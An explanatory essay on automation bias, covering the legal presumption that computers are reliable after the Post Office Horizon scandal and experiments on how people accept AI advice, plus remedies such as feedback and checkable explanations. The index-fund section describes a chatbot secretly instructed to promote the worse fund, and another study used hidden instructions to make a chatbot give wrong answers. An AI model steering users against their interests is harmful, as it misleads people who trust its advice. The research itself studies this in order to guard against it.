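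It is less clear how far the presumption caused the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knew of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone had quoted the presumption. The technology news site DIGIT reported the government's view that the injustice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not prevent. The government is right that no rule about computers can stop a party from misleading a court. But requiring the Post Office to show that Horizon was reliable would have given it a reason to produce the records the subpostmasters lacked.

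Requiring such proof every time would also be a burden, since prosecutors use computer evidence in large numbers of routine cases, including driving offences. The ministry therefore proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or the results of fraud detection, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed excluding breathalyser readings, which is hard to reconcile with this distinction because a breathalyser calculates its result. However, a laboratory can calibrate a breathalyser against known samples, and nobody could check the whole of Horizon that way.

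The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Courts could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or that nobody could reasonably challenge, but they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This would have spared routine cases from formal proof, though defendants would still have needed to know that there was something to challenge.

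Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, told the House that courts in France, Germany and India set stricter conditions for computer evidence and that their criminal justice systems still functioned. He understood from a meeting with the minister that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could make her case under any new process without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister replied.

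Draft rules followed within two months. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved the draft, with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. On 29 June the committee made its next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which left the existing hearsay rules unchanged. The draft concerns how parties introduce computer evidence, and Arbuthnot had warned in March that this approach would leave the presumption itself in place.

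## Wrong advice that users accept, and ways to restore scrutiny

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of paying close attention oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between the resulting errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. A pharmacist makes an error of commission if she refuses to dispense two drugs because her software wrongly warns that they interact. She makes an error of omission if the software misses a real interaction and she overlooks it too.

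Errors of omission can be harder to guard against, because there is no advice on the screen to question. The breast radiologist avoided this kind of error when she wouldn't cancel a biopsy just because her program had left a spot unmarked. Recent experiments with chatbots mainly study errors of commission, since participants ask a question and nearly always get an answer.

### Errors from sensible delegation

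Following wrong advice doesn't prove that someone is biased. In the earlier example of a 90 percent accurate machine and a 70 percent accurate user, a user who always follows the machine loses 7 right answers in 100 questions and gains 27. A researcher who looked only at the 7 lost answers would think the user relied on the machine too much, but the user can do better only if she can recognise those questions.

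Users can catch wrong advice by checking it, but checking takes time. If an answer has a probability *e* of being wrong, a check has a probability *d* of catching the error, and the error would lose the user an amount of time *L*, the check is worth making when it takes less time than *e* × *d* × *L*. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about train times 5 percent of the time, a check catches 80 percent of its errors, and a wrong answer delays a traveller by an hour. The check is then worth making if it takes less than 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. Whether or not the chatbot turns out to be right, a traveller who skips a five-minute check is delegating sensibly, while one who skips a ten-second check is relying on it too readily.

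### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but still thinks about the result. Surrender resembles preemption, in which a person sets aside her own reasons because she has judged the source to be an authority, but someone who surrenders may not notice that she has deferred. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best choice when the system is more accurate than the user.

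Three preregistered experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

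| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. Their average confidence was 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for people without the chatbot.

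Across the three experiments, people who consulted a wrong chatbot followed its answer 73 percent of the time, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. That figure probably overstates how often people gave up their own judgement. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and people without it got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then read the same answer from the chatbot didn't surrender anything. The drop in correct answers, from 45.8 percent without a chatbot to 31.5 percent with access to a wrong one, is a better measure of the harm because it accounts for mistakes people would have made anyway. It includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot, though, so the harm when they did was probably larger.

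The extra confidence was also partly justified, because the chatbot did help. It was correct about half the time, so people with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall, 5 points more than people without it. But their confidence rose by 12 points, which was more than the improvement justified.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer, with or without the chatbot's help, but showed no reliable sign of being worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trust in a chatbot improved people's accuracy when the chatbot was right and reduced it when the chatbot was wrong. Trust seems to make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong, so persuading users to trust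 AI less would not by itself make them better at judging its advice.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects people's decision to guess or decline when they can't answer a question. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers picked details that web pages rarely mention, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

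The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request (314 people) | 36% | 6% | | |
| Stored AI answers on request (310) | 44% | 3% | | |
| The same, with confidence ratings (812) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
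| The same, with reminders of the stakes (843) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer always displayed (853) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, even when participants hadn't asked for the AI's answer. With no money at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly and people with it answered 9.2 percent correctly, so the advice must also have displaced right answers that some of them would have given. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

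Financial stakes led participants to ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but they still answered far too often. Answering made financial sense only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment with reminders, people without the AI were right on 27 percent of the questions and wrong on 32 percent, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. People with the AI were right on 16 percent and wrong on 76 percent, a loss of about 36 cents.

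The participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. If they thought it was right 80 percent of the time, answering was sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the hardest question wrong but often got the others right. A participant who behaved the same way with one of these models would have given fewer wrong answers.

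### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

In both sets of experiments, the AI's errors looked like ordinary mistakes. A company can also instruct a chatbot to give advice that serves the company. In the index-fund experiment from *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), such an instruction cut the share of good choices from 64 to 34 percent. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 chose a fund and the rest played advisors or a bank.

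Each investor first decided how much of 100 units to invest in each of six rounds, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3 percent. Before any change in the index, investing 100 units a round leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units in Fund A and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 in Fund B. For 50 units, the figures are 43.7 and 42.7. Whatever the index does, Fund A returns more on investments of up to 66 units a round, and Fund B returns more on investments of 67 or more.

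Of the investors who received no advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. Those who received advice discussed the choice with an advisor that promoted one of the funds, picked at random.

| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
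| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, moved choices further than the lay advisors did in both directions. Its lead over the professionals was smaller, and less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional. The chatbot could identify the better fund, answering correctly in 99 percent of test cases when the researchers asked it neutrally.

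Investors who talked to the bank's chatbot knew that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus that depended on the investor's choice, but this vague warning about a conflict of interest didn't detectably reduce the chatbot's influence. It didn't reveal which fund earned the bonus, and the promoted fund was as likely to be the better one as the worse one, so a suspicious investor still had to work out the fees to know whether the advice was wrong. Ignoring the chatbot would also have gained investors very little on average. About 64 percent would have chosen well if everyone had ignored it, compared with an average of about 63 percent for those who used it.

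Financial knowledge gave limited protection. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 88 percent chose the better fund without advice, but only 48 percent did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of the 88 percent may have just picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argued that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that providers should have to align their advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and audits. Audits suit this problem because an auditor can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and check its answers, which customers won't do.

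### From experiments to everyday use

These experiments differ in how often the AI was right, and this limits what each can show about ordinary use.

| Experiments | How often the AI was right | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | About half the time | Whether people follow right advice more than wrong advice | How people treat an AI that is usually right |
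| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost never | What people do with wrong advice they can't easily check | Whether access to AI does more harm than good |
| Greubel and colleagues | About half the time | How far a hidden instruction can move a choice | How often companies give such instructions |

Experiments in which an AI is right half the time can show roughly how accurate an AI must be for access to it to help people. If people behaved as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they would solve a larger share of the puzzles with the AI than without it whenever it was right more than 36 percent of the time. The same calculation for the neutral chatbot in the index-fund experiment gives a threshold of about 55 percent. Many systems are well above both thresholds on the questions people usually ask them.

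If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, Shaw and Nave's participants would solve 67 out of 100 puzzles. They would get 26 of the other 33 wrong even though the AI had the right answer, mostly because they hadn't asked it. If they asked every time and accepted every answer, they would solve 90. Always relying on the AI could therefore be the best policy when the AI is good, even if it looks foolish in an experiment with a faulty one. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

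The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI. They would probably consult it more and might catch fewer of its remaining errors. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) on complacency, in which people scrutinise automated aids less as their trust grows.

A system's average success rate can also be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular question. A chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time overall may usually be wrong about obscure films. GPT-5 mini could identify the better fund, but this didn't help investors once the researchers had instructed it to promote the other one. Accepting every answer is a good policy only if the system is reliable on that kind of question and nobody has set it up to mislead.

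Users appear less passive in records of real conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used an AI model to classify 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chats. In about three quarters of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7 percent of those replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

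These records show how often users question answers, but not whether they question the incorrect ones, because nobody established which answers were correct. They also leave out anyone who checked an answer elsewhere without telling the chatbot. Questioning an answer may not help much. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in a chatbot's responses. Some users hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still adopted the wrong answer. Those who resisted the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying a response.

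### How to judge a remedy

A remedy that makes people less likely to accept wrong advice isn't necessarily an improvement, because it may also make them less likely to accept right advice. Suppose a machine answers 100 two-option questions and gets 90 right. If users who reject its answer give the other one, their rejections can correct at most 10 errors but can introduce up to 90.

| | Right advice she accepts | Wrong advice she accepts | Her right answers |
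|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 80% | 83 |
| A remedy that makes her warier of all advice | 70% | 60% | 67 |
| A remedy that helps her spot errors | 90% | 40% | 87 |

General wariness reduces her over-reliance by a quarter, but she gets 16 fewer answers right. Even with the remedy that helps her spot errors, she gets fewer than the 90 right answers she would get by always following the machine, because she is still wrong in more than half the cases where she rejects its advice. Readers can't distinguish these two remedies if an experiment's published results include only how often people accepted wrong advice.

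The payments in the "I don't know" experiments made people reject more of the AI's answers. But almost all the AI's answers were wrong, so the experiments can't show whether the payments would also have made people reject more correct ones.

### Answering first and having to pause

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make it harder to accept advice automatically, for instance by delaying the machine's answer or asking users to commit to their own first. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

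Answering before seeing the machine's advice could help people tell right advice from wrong, because they can notice when it differs from their own answer. But a machine that is more accurate than its user will usually be right when their answers differ, so a user who always keeps her first answer will do worse than if she followed the advice. A pause before deciding gives her time to use what she knows, but no new information.

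The benefit also depends on the task and the person. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. This result matches the experiments in which plausible justifications led people to believe false health claims.

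According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For example, solving a large maze may take several minutes, but anyone can trace a path the AI has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall.

By this standard, a link to the exact sentence in ibuprofen's leaflet would help someone who knows no pharmacology check a chatbot's answer, while an explanation of how the drug affects the kidneys would help little. The standard also explains why a program's circle on a lung scan was more useful to radiologists than an unexplained bone age, since they could look at the circled spot and judge it themselves.

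### Stated accuracy and general warnings

Telling users how accurate a system is can help them decide whether to use it at all. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments with simpler systems, which found that people relied more on systems described as more accurate. Without other information, a user who is right 70 percent of the time should generally follow a machine that is right 90 percent of the time and ignore one that is right 55 percent.

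But a single figure is the same for every answer, so it can't help her pick out the wrong ones. A general warning is even less useful, because it leaves out how often the system is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, lists a randomised trial whose title reports that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. It also describes an intervention that warned people about AI as a source of information. Their general trust in AI fell, but the AI's false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before.

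### Feedback on outcomes

People can also learn how far to rely on a system by finding out whether its answers were right. Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, combined this feedback with payment. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each puzzle they solved and learned at once whether each answer was right. A good remedy should lead people to reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice, and this group did both. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and followed 92 percent of the right advice, compared with 88 percent.

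The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of payment. The chatbot was right or wrong at random, so feedback on one puzzle didn't help participants predict whether its next answer would be right. They could only learn from the feedback that the chatbot was unreliable and that they should work the puzzles out themselves. Without the chatbot, paid participants solved 64 percent of the puzzles, compared with 42 percent in the control group. With the chatbot, paid participants solved 63 percent, so once they were trying hard, an AI that was right half the time no longer helped them on average.

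Jones and colleagues tested feedback on its own. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, of which a pilot group had answered about half correctly. The participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth tested how much the chatbot's record affected participants.

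With feedback after each conversation, participants went along with the consistently right chatbot 67 percent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the right one 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent. All participants had answered the questions before talking to the chatbot, but this was not enough to protect them. Discussion also did little to expose false claims. Arguing for the truth made chatbots more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answers.

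Feedback taught participants which chatbot to rely on, but it didn't teach them to spot a false answer from a chatbot they had come to trust. In the first experiment, 24 of the 123 students heard their chatbot argue for a wrong answer after it had been right four times in a row. Their confidence moved towards that answer about as far as the whole group's did. The estimate is rough because so few students were in this position, but the result makes sense, since a good record gives people reason to believe the next answer without showing them which answer will be wrong.

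Broader evidence also favours feedback, though less firmly. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when it outperformed them. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence accounted for this difference.

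Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that participants were given the right answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74. The table compares how the human and AI performed together with how the better of the two performed alone, in standard deviations.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
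|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help once feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable. For instance, a doctor who sees the region a classifier highlighted and later sees the biopsy result could learn that the classifier is often wrong about scars. Without the biopsy results, the highlighting may only make the classifier look competent.

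The evidence for this is tentative. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Feedback is also scarce outside experiments. A driver who follows her app learns how long its route took, but not how long the other road would have taken. A woman who takes ibuprofen and feels fine can't conclude that it was safe, because kidney damage may not cause symptoms at first.

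Users can get some feedback on a chatbot's accuracy by checking a sample of its answers. If a user checks 20 randomly chosen answers on one subject and finds no mistakes, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of the chatbot's answers on that subject are wrong. That may be good enough for recipes, but not for drug doses. She can't tell from the sample which later answers will be wrong, so she should look up every dose before she takes it.
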